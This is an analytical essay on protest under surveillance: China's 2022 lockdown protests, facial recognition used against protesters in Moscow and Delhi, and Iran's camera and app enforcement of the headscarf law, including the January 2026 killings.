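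Neighbours who had barely spoken before set up chat groups to order vegetables in bulk and find medicine for each other. These were emergent groups much like those that form after earthquakes. People also complained in them, and could see that their neighbours were as angry as they were. The groups showed members' names and flat numbers and ran on WeChat, a Chinese app that the authorities can monitor, so they were poor places to plan a march, but neighbours could still use them to agree to go downstairs together and argue with the local committee about a locked gate.

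For most of 2022, anger about lockdowns did not lead to a national protest. In September, a bus taking people to quarantine in Guizhou province crashed, killing 27. The crash caused an outcry online but no wave of street protests. On 13 October, a man named Peng Lifa hung banners on a bridge in Beijing calling for an end to lockdowns and the removal of Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party. Police took him away. In Granovetter's terms, Peng had a threshold of zero. Almost nobody followed him in public for the next six weeks.

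On 11 November the government announced twenty measures to relax its zero-COVID policy, but cases rose and many cities tightened their lockdowns anyway. Residents could now tell local officials that they were breaking national rules, which was much safer than opposing the rules. That month, workers at Foxconn's huge iPhone factory in Zhengzhou also fought with guards and police over pay and conditions, and videos of the clashes spread before censors could remove them all.

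### From the Urumqi fire to the blank paper

On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed ten people by the official count. Much of the city had been under some form of lockdown for more than 100 days. Many people believed barriers had trapped residents or delayed the fire engines. Officials denied this, and one suggested that some residents' ability to rescue themselves had been too weak, which caused more anger.

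As with the collapsed schools in Wenchuan, people could blame officials for the deaths. But while the Wenchuan parents had lost children in particular schools, anyone in China who had lived behind a locked gate in 2022 could imagine dying in the same way. The passengers on the Guizhou bus had also died because of the policy, so this alone probably can't explain why people protested in November and not in September. By November they had seen Peng's banners, the Foxconn videos and a promise of relief that local officials did not keep.

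Crowds marched in Urumqi the next evening, and city officials soon said they would ease the lockdown in stages. On the 26th, people in Shanghai gathered to mourn on a street named after Urumqi, and some chanted for Xi to step down. The same day, a student at a university in Nanjing stood on some steps holding a blank sheet of paper, and others joined. By the 27th, people had gathered in Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities, and on many university campuses.

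Protesters in Hong Kong had held up blank paper in 2020, after a security law made many slogans dangerous. The paper worked well as a shared sign because anyone could find a sheet and it had no words for a keyword filter to match. It also produced common knowledge of the kind Chwe describes. The paper meant something only if onlookers already knew what the protesters were leaving unsaid, so each person who understood it learned that the people around them did too.

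Videos of the sign spread between cities faster than censors could delete them. Some people used software that gets around China's internet controls to send footage to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, who published it on Twitter. Others in China used the same kind of software to see it there. Most people in China did not use Twitter, but those who did could watch the protests spread nearly in real time.

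Cameras did not prevent the protests. One reason may be that many people came to mourn the victims of a fire and thought that lighting a candle was unlikely to get them arrested. Nearly everyone was also wearing a mask because of Covid. The protests' spread across cities also made people safer, at least on the night, because each city's police had to deal with their own crowd. These explanations are all plausible, and we can't tell from the events alone which mattered most.

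### How the police found people afterwards

By 28 November police had filled the protest sites. In Shanghai and Beijing they stopped passers-by and searched their phones for foreign apps. Over the following days they called participants or went to their homes. Some told reporters that they had covered their faces and could not understand how the police had found them. Police had told some of them that their phones had been near the protest.

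Police identified protesters after the fact, and phone records seem to have been at least as important as cameras. A phone connects to nearby cell towers even when a mask hides its owner's face from cameras. It is unclear how much facial recognition added, because police had no reason to explain how they had identified a particular person. There is also no reliable public count of the people they questioned or detained. Some participants spent months in custody, while others got only a warning.

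The street protests were over within days. On 7 December the government dropped most of the policy, letting people with mild infections stay at home and ending most compulsory testing.

The protests probably hastened the easing of the lockdown rules, but the government had begun to relax them before the fire. Cases had reached record levels, and local governments were running out of money for testing. It is also unclear whether the police stopped the protests. They were identifying participants while the government was removing the reason to protest, so there is no way to tell how long people would have kept coming out if the lockdowns had continued.

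The study of police purchases can't settle this either, because it covers unrest only up to 2020. A useful test would compare cities with similar lockdowns and similar numbers of students, to see whether protests that November were smaller where police had bought more facial recognition. That test still wouldn't measure the effect of phone tracking.

### Protest since 2022

People in China protest far more often than outsiders tend to assume. Freedom House has recorded 15,820 acts of dissent since June 2022, most of them gatherings in public places. It found 3,704 in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44%. It found only 846 in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025.

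Freedom House does not believe that protest has really halved. It gets much of its information from Chinese social media, partly with an algorithm that finds posts about protests, and it blames much of the fall in its count on the censorship campaign of February 2026. Its preliminary estimate is that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about 50% between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. That could account for the whole fall in the count. But fewer protests would also lead to fewer posts, so the estimate doesn't prove that protest has stayed at the same level.

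The true number of protests is certainly higher than Freedom House's count. A sociologist at Tsinghua University, whom King and colleagues cite, estimated that there were 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. If there were as many by the same definition in 2025, Freedom House found about 3% of them.

In the latest quarter, homeowners led 36% of the recorded protests, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Homeowners used to protest mainly against developers who took their money and didn't finish their flats. Now 55% of their protests are against the companies that manage their buildings, typically over high fees or the misuse of maintenance funds. Small businesses are also protesting more, mostly over unpaid bills and rents.

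### Why protests stay local

One reason is that a local protest can succeed without changing the government, as when a management company lowers a fee or a factory pays its wages. According to some of the research King and colleagues cite, authoritarian governments may even welcome narrow protests, because they show officials where people are discontented and let them deal with the discontent. Local officials also have a reason to settle, because their superiors judge them partly by how much collective action takes place in their area.

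Local protesters can also coordinate more easily. Flat owners in one compound share a grievance, an opponent and probably a chat group, and they can see from their windows whether anyone has turned up. People angry about management fees in two distant cities have no such connection, and they are complaining about different companies.

Facial recognition probably deters these protesters less, too. A homeowner protesting outside her own building is already identifiable, because the management company has her name and address, and she may want officials to know who is owed money. A student chanting against the head of the Communist Party has much more to lose from being recognised. This would help explain how local protest can rise alongside surveillance, although the study of police purchases found that AI weakened the effect of the weather on local unrest as well.

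The government tolerates local protest only up to a point. Freedom House found signs of repression, ranging from police presence to violence, in 48% of small-business protests since January 2025, compared with 39% before. The government is also wary of lasting organisations. CIVICUS Monitor, which rates civic freedom around the world, reports that the authorities have shut down critical civil society groups. Homeowners may legally form owners' committees, but officials and management companies often obstruct them. There were 18 protests connected with these committees in the second quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Some were by residents who thought their committee was working with the management company.

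Repression can make a local protest much larger. In August 2025 a video of students bullying a teenage girl spread from Jiangyou, in Sichuan province. Hundreds of people went to the government building to complain about how officials had handled the case. After police cracked down, thousands protested that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which hundreds of people protested over harm to one person or, in one case, to animals. It thinks any individual tragedy could set off such a protest, but 30 cases in a country of 1.4 billion people suggest that most do not.

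The protest in Jiangyou drew attention across the country, and its slogans went well beyond the bullying case, but it did not set off a wave of protests like the one that followed the Urumqi fire. People elsewhere could sympathise with the girl without having a demand of their own. Zero-Covid was unusual because a single policy had disrupted life in nearly every city, and everyone knew who had ordered it.

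Even protests under the same city government may have little connection. On 8 June 2026, people in Chongqing, a municipality about the size of Austria, gathered outside the home of a man whom activists accused of adopting pets and killing them. Police detained some of them, which brought more people out, and the protest lasted until a crackdown on the fourth day. On the evening of 8 June, in another district 300 kilometres away, hundreds of residents carried the body of a drowned boy to a government office because officers at the reservoir had not rescued him in time. Both crowds were angry at how officials had behaved, but they wanted different things from different offices, and the police dealt with them separately.

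## Moscow and Delhi: facial recognition at protests with and without independent courts

Police in Moscow and Delhi have both used live facial recognition around protests, so the two cities allow a rough comparison of how much courts, newspapers and penalties matter when the tools are similar. Moscow police had to give a court some evidence for each fine, so their use of cameras left written records, whereas Chinese police seldom had to explain how they had found someone after the protests of November 2022. Delhi police have had to defend their use of cameras before judges who sometimes rule against the government.

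### Moscow: arrests after the rally

In January 2021 the Russian authorities jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and police detained thousands of people at the protests that followed. For the next rally, Navalny's team asked supporters to register on a website that displayed the number of sign-ups, and promised to announce a date once it reached 500,000. Cautious people could wait until enough others had registered. But the list of email addresses leaked in April, and the Moscow metro and other employers dismissed workers who appeared on it.

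The rally took place on 21 April, before the counter reached its target. Police in Moscow detained few people that evening and went to participants' homes later. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group that records political arrests, knew of at least 454 people detained in 2021 after a protest rather than during it, 363 of them over the April rally. If 10,000 people had marched, that would have been fewer than 4% of them, but participants could no longer assume they were safe once they got home.

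Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reports, from a review of more than 2,000 Moscow court cases, that cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. The surveillance footage used in these cases usually came from the city's information technology department. Courts fined some people and sentenced others to jail or compulsory labour. About 90% of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed. When judges dropped a case or sent it back to the police, they often cited procedural errors or a lack of evidence, so the hearings were not entirely a formality.

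The review is better evidence about cameras than about facial recognition. Several of the cases directly mention a matching algorithm, and some a comparison between passport photos and city footage. An officer could also recognise a known activist in a video without software. But police had little reason to describe their software in court files, so it may have been used in more cases than the files suggest.

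### From naming protesters to stopping them in the metro

As early as 2019, Moscow police used surveillance cameras to track down a protester after his protest. Nikolai Glukhin had travelled on the metro with a life-size cut-out of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed activist, and a banner about Kotov's case. Officers from the police centre for countering extremism found a video of the trip on Telegram, traced Glukhin's movements through surveillance footage and detained him in a metro carriage on a later journey. They treated the earlier trip as an unauthorised one-man picket.

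On 4 July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. No document in the case explicitly recorded that police had used facial recognition. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) explains that the court considered their use of it proven from Glukhin's account and the form of the police search, and relied particularly on an OVD-Info report. The court also found that Russia had no legal framework limiting the technology. The ruling had little practical effect because Russia had stopped carrying out the court's judgments.

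By 2022 police were using a system called Sfera to detain people in the metro before they could protest. OVD-Info reports that these preventive detentions rose sharply that year. The detentions took place on public holidays and other days when the authorities expected trouble, whether or not anyone had planned a protest.

Court papers from two cases show how the stops worked. On 22 August 2022, Russia's flag day, a Sfera operator texted officers that a woman on the system's list for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. The officers asked her to leave her train and took her to the police unit. On 30 September, an officer at another station received an alert at 19:44 about a man walking through the entrance hall, and police detained him on the platform two minutes later. They had been looking for him since 21 September, the day President Putin announced the mobilisation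 of reservists for the war in Ukraine.

In some cases police admitted that they had listed people because of an earlier prosecution for protesting. Police could therefore identify a protester from video and fine them in 2021, then use cameras to find and detain them on the way to a rally in 2022. People with a record of protesting are also more likely than most to be among the first to join a new protest. The penalty for the stop itself could be slight. After one stop on 23 September 2022, police gave the detainee a spoken reprimand and a warning, so the main consequence was losing the day.

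By August 2023 OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used facial recognition against dissenters, including at least 141 preventive detentions. OVD-Info is not a neutral observer, because it also helps detainees sue, but it did publish extracts from the court papers. It had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits by the end of 2022. In every case it knew of, the court of first instance refused to find the detention illegal. When sued, Moscow's transport department would not explain the legal status of people on the Sfera lists, arguing that the lawsuit was an attempt to expose technical details.

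Reports put Moscow's network at a little over 100,000 cameras in January 2020 and more than 200,000 by 2023. They often omit how many supplied images for face matching, so the totals don't show how many people the system could recognise.

Large street protests in Moscow had almost stopped by the end of 2022, but it is impossible to say how much facial recognition contributed. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, parliament made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The authorities blocked or closed most of the remaining independent media. Hundreds of thousands of people left the country, probably including many who would have protested. Any of these changes could have ended the protests without facial recognition, and the 141 known preventive detentions are few for a city of about 13 million.

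### Delhi: a sit-in under live facial recognition

The Delhi protests of 2026 began after questions leaked from NEET-UG, India's entrance test for medical schools. On 20 June protesters started a sit-in and hunger strike at Jantar Mantar, then the city's main designated protest site, to demand the resignation of the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan. Their leaders came from a youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP).

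Everyone who had sat the exam shared the grievance, and student organisations provided some existing ties. As with the Monday prayers in Leipzig, people knew where to go without an invitation. They could see online that others were there, because protesters and influencers constantly filmed. The government made this harder from 17 July by suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site. It issued six such orders in seven days, according to a legal challenge described in Outlook India's *Plea Against Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar Withdrawn from Delhi HC*.

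A march towards Parliament on 20 July ended in clashes, and police opened ten cases for offences including rioting and assaulting public servants. Pradhan resigned five days later. The CJP then called off the protest after 36 days, according to ETV Bharat's *PIL Over Surveillance At Jantar Mantar Protest Infructuous, Centre Tells Delhi HC* (2026).

Delhi Police had parked vans at the site with 360-degree cameras, live facial recognition and number-plate readers. According to The New Indian Express, the police bought their first facial recognition software in 2018, after a court order about tracing missing children, and within a year were reportedly using it on crowds at political gatherings. Until recently they had mainly searched footage after an event, but the vans could check faces while people were still there.

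Delhi's fixed camera network is much smaller than Moscow's. The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny* cites an estimate of about 25,000 connected cameras, and police said 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working in February 2026. But the network's size matters less when protesters stay in one place for five weeks and police can drive cameras to them.

### What an 80% match means

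In earlier replies to right-to-information requests, Delhi Police said they treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. The score is the software's measure of how alike two faces are. A score of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that the faces belong to the same person, because that chance also depends on how many people the system scans and how many of them are on the list.

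Suppose the vans scan 50,000 people, 100 of whom are on a watchlist. The system correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 500 other people. That makes about 100 wrong matches and 90 right ones, so more than half of the people it flags are not on the list. These error rates are hypothetical, and the real ones depend on the light, the camera angle and the density of the crowd, which are hard to control outdoors. Lowering the match threshold would find more of the listed people but also wrongly flag more of the others.

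On 18 August the police told the Supreme Court that they had used facial recognition at the site only to find people with criminal records. They said it had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July, as Roy reported in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. The police said these people had cases of murder, rape and child abuse against them, according to The Indian Express' *Can Delhi Police use facial recognition on protesters?* (2026). Those cases may not have led to convictions.

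The figure of 2,873 is hard to judge without knowing how many people came. It would be 5.7% of a crowd of 50,000 and 1.4% of a crowd of 200,000. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, said in November that a match only starts an investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *'Why Are You Treating Court Like A Fish Market'*, he told the judges that officers then check mobile tower locations and gather information from neighbours. These checks should catch some errors, but after a wrong match, police may look up where an innocent person's phone has been and let the neighbours know they are asking about that person.

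The claim that police looked only for people with records can be true, at most, of the live system, because police said after the clashes that they were also using footage from AI-enabled cameras to identify people who had allegedly been violent on the march.

### What the courts did about it

During the sit-in, Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the students' union at Delhi's Jawaharlal Nehru University, petitioned the Delhi High Court to stop the surveillance. She alleged that police filmed people eating, resting and seeking medical help, and filmed women whose clothes were soaked by the rain. She also alleged that officers had threatened to send students' pictures to their parents and universities. The police denied any intrusive surveillance.

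Mehta argued that police film every protest so they can identify those responsible if something goes wrong. DNA's *CJP Jantar Mantar Protest* quotes him calling a claim to privacy in a public place "ironical", since the protesters were filming each other. Ghosh's lawyer replied that no law governs how the state collects, stores and uses such recordings, although even telephone tapping has a protocol. Mehta's argument is reasonable as a defence of filming but weaker as a defence of face matching, because a student's video of the crowd does not connect each face to a police database.

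The High Court did not rule on the question during the protest. Two days after it ended, the judges advised Ghosh to wait for the situation to calm down and file a more general petition. On 28 July they repeated the advice and set the next hearing for 25 August, as ETV Bharat reported in Hindi that day. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a separate challenge to the facial recognition.

The Supreme Court eventually did more. On 22 July it refused to urgently hear a complaint about police violence, and the chief justice said the bench was "not interested in videos" of it, according to Scroll.in's *‘Don’t waste our time’* (2026). Six days later the court temporarily barred coercive action against the protesters, ordered the release of detained minors without criminal records, and told the authorities to preserve all their footage, according to The Week's *SC orders release of NEET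 protesters without criminal records* (2026).

The court later quashed the cases against students but let police act against the 2,873 people, as Hindustan Times' *No individual, group can occupy a designated protest site indefinitely* reports. The judges allowed police to use a list produced with facial recognition before deciding whether using the technology was lawful. They were still considering that question on 3 November. They said it went beyond the presence of cameras in a public place, and that they would have to examine whether matching faces against databases affected privacy and served a legitimate aim.

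### Thousands of detentions in October

Protest in Delhi was still restricted after the ruling for the students. In October the CJP and opposition parties demanded that Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner, resign over alleged irregularities in a revision of the electoral rolls. Heavy security prevented a mass gathering they had planned at Jantar Mantar for 11 October. ETV Bharat's *Plea Against Detentions During Anti-CEC Protests* (2026) says police reportedly detained more than 7,000 people in connection with the gathering. The police told the Supreme Court that they had detained nobody at a protest on 10 October, but that statement does not cover the detentions alleged for the next day.

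The authorities also closed metro stations and cancelled trains, although the Supreme Court had ordered on 9 October that such travel not be completely prohibited. At a special sitting two days later, the judges found enough evidence of contempt to demand an explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Anti-CEC Protest Supreme Court Hearing LIVE*. The same day, police ended Jantar Mantar's status as a protest site and named three other grounds instead. The court declined to restore the site's status immediately, according to Mishra's *SC orders preservation of Delhi protest footage, issues notices to Centre*.

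Police then used preventive detention against known organisers. On 16 October they arrested Neha Bora, the president of a national student association, on her way to a march. They released her the next day and told her to sign a 10,000-rupee bond to keep the peace. ETV Bharat's *Delhi HC Rejects Neha Bora's Plea Against Police Notice* (2026) reports that the High Court dismissed her challenge. Abhijit Dipke, the CJP's founder, had to sign a 50,000-rupee bond to keep the peace for a year.

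The reported 7,000 detentions are about 50 times the 141 preventive ones that OVD-Info had linked to facial recognition in Russia. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers a mass round-up and the second covers cases that a human rights group could document individually. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat preventive detention as a product of the technology. Police could recognise Dipke without a camera, and closing a metro station delays everyone who would have used it. It is unclear whether facial recognition played any part in the October detentions.

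### London's first use at a protest

The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest in London on 16 May 2026. The police argue that the technology finds wanted people quickly and that officers do not keep the biometric data of anyone who isn't on the watchlist. Civil liberties groups object that everyone who passes the cameras must still submit to an identity check, and that some people will stay away from lawful protests as a result.

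In 2018, South Wales Police used facial recognition on people at a peaceful demonstration outside an arms fair in Cardiff. Two years later, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the system had been unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the system. The judges did not ban the technology, and police forces continued to use it under revised rules.

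### Does it keep people at home?

Ghosh's petition stated that the threats to students had deterred people from joining, but it did not measure the effect. The London Policing Ethics Panel's *Final Report on Live Facial Recognition* (2019) used a survey of 1,092 Londoners, in which 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using the technology. The question was about events in general, and someone who told an interviewer they would stay away might still go to a protest if they had a strong grievance. In Delhi, young people kept a sit-in going for weeks in front of the cameras.

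The length of that sit-in doesn't prove that nobody was deterred, either. Without the vans, the crowd might have been twice as large or the same size. Even a reliable daily count would not by itself show whether the vans kept people away, because police may send more vans when they expect more people. The Chinese study of police purchases used the weather to deal with a similar problem, but it counted incidents of unrest, not the people who attended or stayed away.

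An experiment on whether facial recognition deters protesters would have to ask people beforehand whether they planned to go, tell a random half of them about the cameras, and find out later who went. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment using information about turnout. Before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, the researchers surveyed university students and told some of them how many fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go. The idea of safety in numbers would suggest the opposite, so predictions about facial recognition based on theory alone also deserve some caution.

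### How much the courts explain

The Delhi protesters got their minister's resignation and had their cases quashed, while the Moscow protesters were fined and put on a watchlist. The order of events in Delhi doesn't fit well with the idea that independent courts made the difference. The minister resigned on 25 July, and the Supreme Court first protected the protesters on 28 July. While people were deciding whether to join the sit-in, the High Court had not ruled and the Supreme Court had just refused an urgent hearing, so courts could have encouraged them only through a general belief that judges would probably help in the end.

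The demands also differed. The Indian government could give up one minister and carry on, whereas Navalny's supporters were asking Putin to free his best-known opponent. Delhi's two rounds of protest are a better comparison, because the courts, the police and the cameras were much the same in October as in July. The police were far more restrictive in October. One possible reason is that the October protesters were questioning how the country ran its elections, which threatened the government more than an exam leak did. Another is that the authorities had seen in July what a long sit-in could achieve.

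Penalties probably deter protesters more than the cameras do. A protester in Moscow who appeared on video in 2021 faced a fine or jail, with about a one in ten chance of winning an appeal. A student in Delhi in July 2026 faced a criminal case that the Supreme Court later cancelled. Protesters who expect a court to cancel their case have less reason to fear being recognised. But courts cannot cancel some penalties, such as having a photograph sent to a student's parents.

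The press also affected how protests started. The October protests followed an investigation by The Indian Express into the Election Commission. Reporters in Delhi complained of obstruction and detention, and the police argued that the court's protection for journalists did not cover influencers, according to Mathur's *Content creators subject to general law, not press protection*. Still, newspapers could publish the accusations, and the police had to answer them in court. In Russia, censorship, wartime laws and face matching became more severe at the same time after February 2022, so a comparison with Delhi cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

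Independent judges may have made the Delhi recordings more likely to last. Ghosh had asked for the protesters' data to be permanently destroyed. The Supreme Court ordered the police to preserve their footage and keep it out of the public domain, because it was also evidence of how officers had behaved, which a court needs when investigating police violence. But as long as the police hold the recordings, they can also search them for faces unless the court forbids it.

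## Iran: everyday refusal of the headscarf law under camera enforcement

The protesters in Moscow and Delhi had to gather, so police knew where to point their cameras. A woman in Iran who goes out without a headscarf also breaks the law in public, but she can do it alone. The Islamic Republic made the hijab compulsory in the early 1980s, and from the 2000s patrols known as the morality police stopped and detained women over their clothes. After mass protests in 2022, the authorities added new ways to identify women who refused to wear it, but four years later uncovered hair was common.

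### Refusal without a movement

The sociologist Asef Bayat calls this kind of behaviour a nonmovement. *Non-Movements as Social Activism*, a review of one of his books, summarises it as collective action by "non-collective actors", such as women, students, young people and the urban poor. Many people do the same forbidden thing separately, without leaders or meetings. Bayat told the Eutopia Institute that participants often have no connection to one another and that each benefits immediately. The free-rider problem therefore hardly arises, since a woman who leaves the refusing to others still wears a scarf herself.

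People in a nonmovement can still influence each other. Bayat uses the term "passive network" for strangers who recognise, just by seeing each other, that they are in the same position. A woman who sees five women without headscarves in her metro carriage learns that others are refusing and that nobody has stopped them so far that day. The enslaved people in Milan's example who feigned illness had to hide their refusal, so they could learn much less from each other.

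An essay in Informed Comment (2020) argues that skilled repression pushes opponents into less risky, everyday forms of action, and gives Iranian women as the main example. But this idea can cover almost any common offence. Some women may leave the scarf at home as a protest, and others because it is hot. Both weaken the rule, but going without a scarf is poor evidence of what a woman thinks of the government.

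### From the morality police to text messages

On 13 September 2022 the morality police in Tehran detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish Iranian, for wearing an "improper" hijab. She died three days later. The authorities blamed natural causes, but a UN-mandated investigation concluded that physical violence in custody had killed her. Protests spread across the country under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and women burned their headscarves. Gulf News' *Iran’s women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* cites a UN committee's figure of more than 550 protesters killed, including at least 68 children. Bayat (2023), in *O Irã está à beira de outra revolução?* ("Is Iran on the verge of another revolution?"), called the protests the most serious and prolonged unrest the Islamic Republic had faced.

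The street protests died down in most places, but not in Zahedan, in the south-east, where a human rights group had recorded 103 casualties in a single day. People there kept protesting after Friday prayers throughout 2023, although the security forces were as violent as before. The weekly prayers gave them a time and place to meet, as the Monday prayers had in Leipzig.

The best account of what replaced the patrols is the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Iran has never let the mission into the country, so it relies on interviews, documents and footage. The mission obtained a copy of Nazer, a mobile app that the police offer on their website. Police officers and members of the public vetted by the authorities can use it to report a woman without a hijab in a vehicle, entering the place, time and number plate. The system flags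 the vehicle to the police and immediately texts its registered owner, warning that the police will impound the vehicle if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

In UN Geneva's *HRC Press Conference* (2025), Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, described the app as a way to complain about someone who has "just passed by", but the written report mentions only vehicles. A number plate identifies a car but not the woman in it. If her father or husband owns the car, he gets the warning, which may cause her trouble at home but doesn't prove to the police who she is.

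The authorities also flew drones over Tehran and the south in April 2024 to look for women without headscarves. In 2025 women in three provinces received warnings on their own phones. Whoever sent the warnings could have found each woman's number by matching her face, but also from a number plate or an identity check.

There is much less evidence for facial recognition than for the app. In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify uncovered women and send them warnings, but the announcement does not establish what the cameras could do. The UN Human Rights Council stated only that facial recognition software had "reportedly" been installed at the entrance gate of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran in April 2024. Some newspapers dropped that qualification. The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf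 violations, UN report warns* stated that the authorities had installed the software. It described cameras on major roads only as "believed to be involved", but Dawn, citing the BBC, reported their use against uncovered women as a fact.

According to Al-Monitor (2025), Ali included facial recognition among the tools she called "very far-reaching and highly intrusive", so she may have been referring to its use beyond a single university gate. But none of these accounts includes a count of women identified by facial recognition. Nazer doesn't need it, because a person spots the woman and the software only links the plate to the owner's record.

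### The stricter law and what women did

In April 2024 the police began a nationwide campaign called the Noor plan, which sent officers to confront women without the hijab. One human rights group counted at least 618 arrests under it that year. Courts also summoned more women in the second half of 2024, sometimes on the evidence of "pictures submitted by the police". Most of those sentenced received a fine, but some received a flogging.

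Parliament had meanwhile passed a "hijab and chastity" law that would increase surveillance and punish refusal with up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $12,000. It was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. The next day, the Supreme National Security Council announced that it had suspended the law for review. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had promised before his election to ease enforcement, still hadn't signed the law by March 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

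Older laws against going without a headscarf remained in force. In April 2025 officials said they had issued more than 97,500 warnings over the New Year holiday. That October the head of a Tehran body that promotes virtue announced volunteer squads, totaling 80,000 trained people, to monitor compliance. Both figures are officials' claims, and the second mostly describes a plan.

Journalists nevertheless describe growing refusal. Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that the patrols had largely vanished from the streets, though the change was uneven and could still reverse. In August 2026, Karimi and Lister described widespread defiance, especially among young women, in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*. AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) found the same a month later. These are impressions, with no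 figures for the share of women who go uncovered, and what reporters see in Tehran may not hold in a small religious town.

### Why identification did not restore compliance

If two million women regularly went out uncovered in 2024, the 618 known arrests would mean a risk of arrest of about 1 in 3,200 over the year. If the human rights group missed nine arrests out of ten, the risk would still be about 1 in 320. A woman might find even that frightening, given how Amini died, but she would also know many women who had refused and were still free.

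The limited capacity of courts and jails probably isn't the main explanation, since officials who can issue 97,500 warnings over a holiday could probably issue many fines too. The new law would have allowed large fines, but the leadership chose not to use it. In 2025 the government told the UN mission that officials were still debating whether the penalties should be criminal or civil.

The leadership may have hesitated to enforce the law because it feared another uprising, which is how Gulf News and AP explain it. Each time an officer drags a woman into a van, she could die or a video of the arrest could spread, and Amini's case showed what could follow. Karimi and Lister also mention a simpler explanation, that the government was busy with a war, a damaged economy and a change of leadership. If officials were merely busy, enforcement should return when the war ends, but if they fear a backlash,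 it may not.

Cameras may also deter these women less because, like the Chinese homeowners who protest outside their own buildings, they aren't trying to hide. Deterrence then depends on the punishment that follows identification. If thousands of women get a text message and nothing else happens, they have reason to worry less about the next one. Impounding a car is a real punishment, so some women may have covered their hair while driving but not while walking.

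Refusal also spreads without any communication that the authorities could block. Bare heads are easy to count on a busy street in Tehran, unlike Egypt's shrinking loaves, and each woman can see that others notice them too. A woman who will go bareheaded only if one in five others do can check every morning whether enough have joined, and put her scarf back on if she has misjudged. Backing out of a march is harder once the police have closed the street.

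Warning texts and vehicle seizures may still have kept some women from uncovering their hair sooner. Nobody has compared refusal in areas with many cameras and areas with few.

The authorities have since put more pressure on businesses. A café owner can't hide in a crowd and could lose their livelihood if the police close the café. The UN Human Rights Council counted at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses closed between June and October 2025 for serving women without the hijab. According to Karimi and Lister, the authorities closed at least seven more in Tehran in one day in July 2026. A few dozen closures are easy to carry out and can frighten thousands of other owners into turning away women without the hijab. Closures also make it less likely that police will injure a woman in front of a crowd.

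### The killings of January 2026

Protests over the economy and living conditions began on 28 December 2025 and quickly reached all 31 provinces. The day after they began, President Pezeshkian wrote of the need to listen to the protesters. As the demands widened to fundamental political change, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei distinguished protesters from "rioters", who he said should be "put in their place". By then, security forces had killed at least 28 people in eight provinces, according to a human rights group whose count the UN Human Rights Council cites.

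On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people were going out to protest, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The killing increased sharply soon afterwards. Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. The Straits Times' *US-Israeli war created ‘horrific’ situation for Iranians* gives counts from two rights groups, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) and Norway-based Iran Human Rights. Both groups say their counts are minimums.

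| Source | People killed | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | 3,117 | security forces, and 690 people the authorities called "rioters" |
| Iran Human Rights | 4,200 | killings it has documented |
| HRANA | 7,007 | 6,488 protesters, with security forces and others |

Amnesty International has not given a total, but its lead researcher on Iran told AFP there was "no doubt" that the forces had killed thousands within 48 hours. *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) mentions "some estimates" of more than 30,000, which is too vague to check. Even the official figure is more than five times the UN committee's figure of 550 protesters for 2022. The Straits Times gives over 3,000 for 2022 as well, but this is probably a mistake, because it is so far from the UN figure.

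If two million people were on the streets and 6,488 of them died, each faced about a 1 in 300 chance of being killed. The large crowd lowered each person's risk, but most people would fear that remaining chance of death far more than a fine.

The communications shutdown should have kept some people at home by stopping them from learning that other cities were protesting. But it may also have led others to go out, because they didn't know how many had died elsewhere. It also made the deaths harder to count. The authorities eased it on 28 January and cut the internet again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. People in the same street can still see uncovered hair during a shutdown, so shutdowns are much less useful against the headscarf refusal than against a march.

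### Tolerated refusal and a challenge to the regime

Women were going uncovered in Tehran in December 2025, but the state was still willing to use force. By one rights group's estimate, the authorities had arrested over 50,000 people in connection with the protests by mid-February. That is about 80 times the known Noor plan arrests for the whole of 2024, so the small number of arrests over the hijab was largely a choice.

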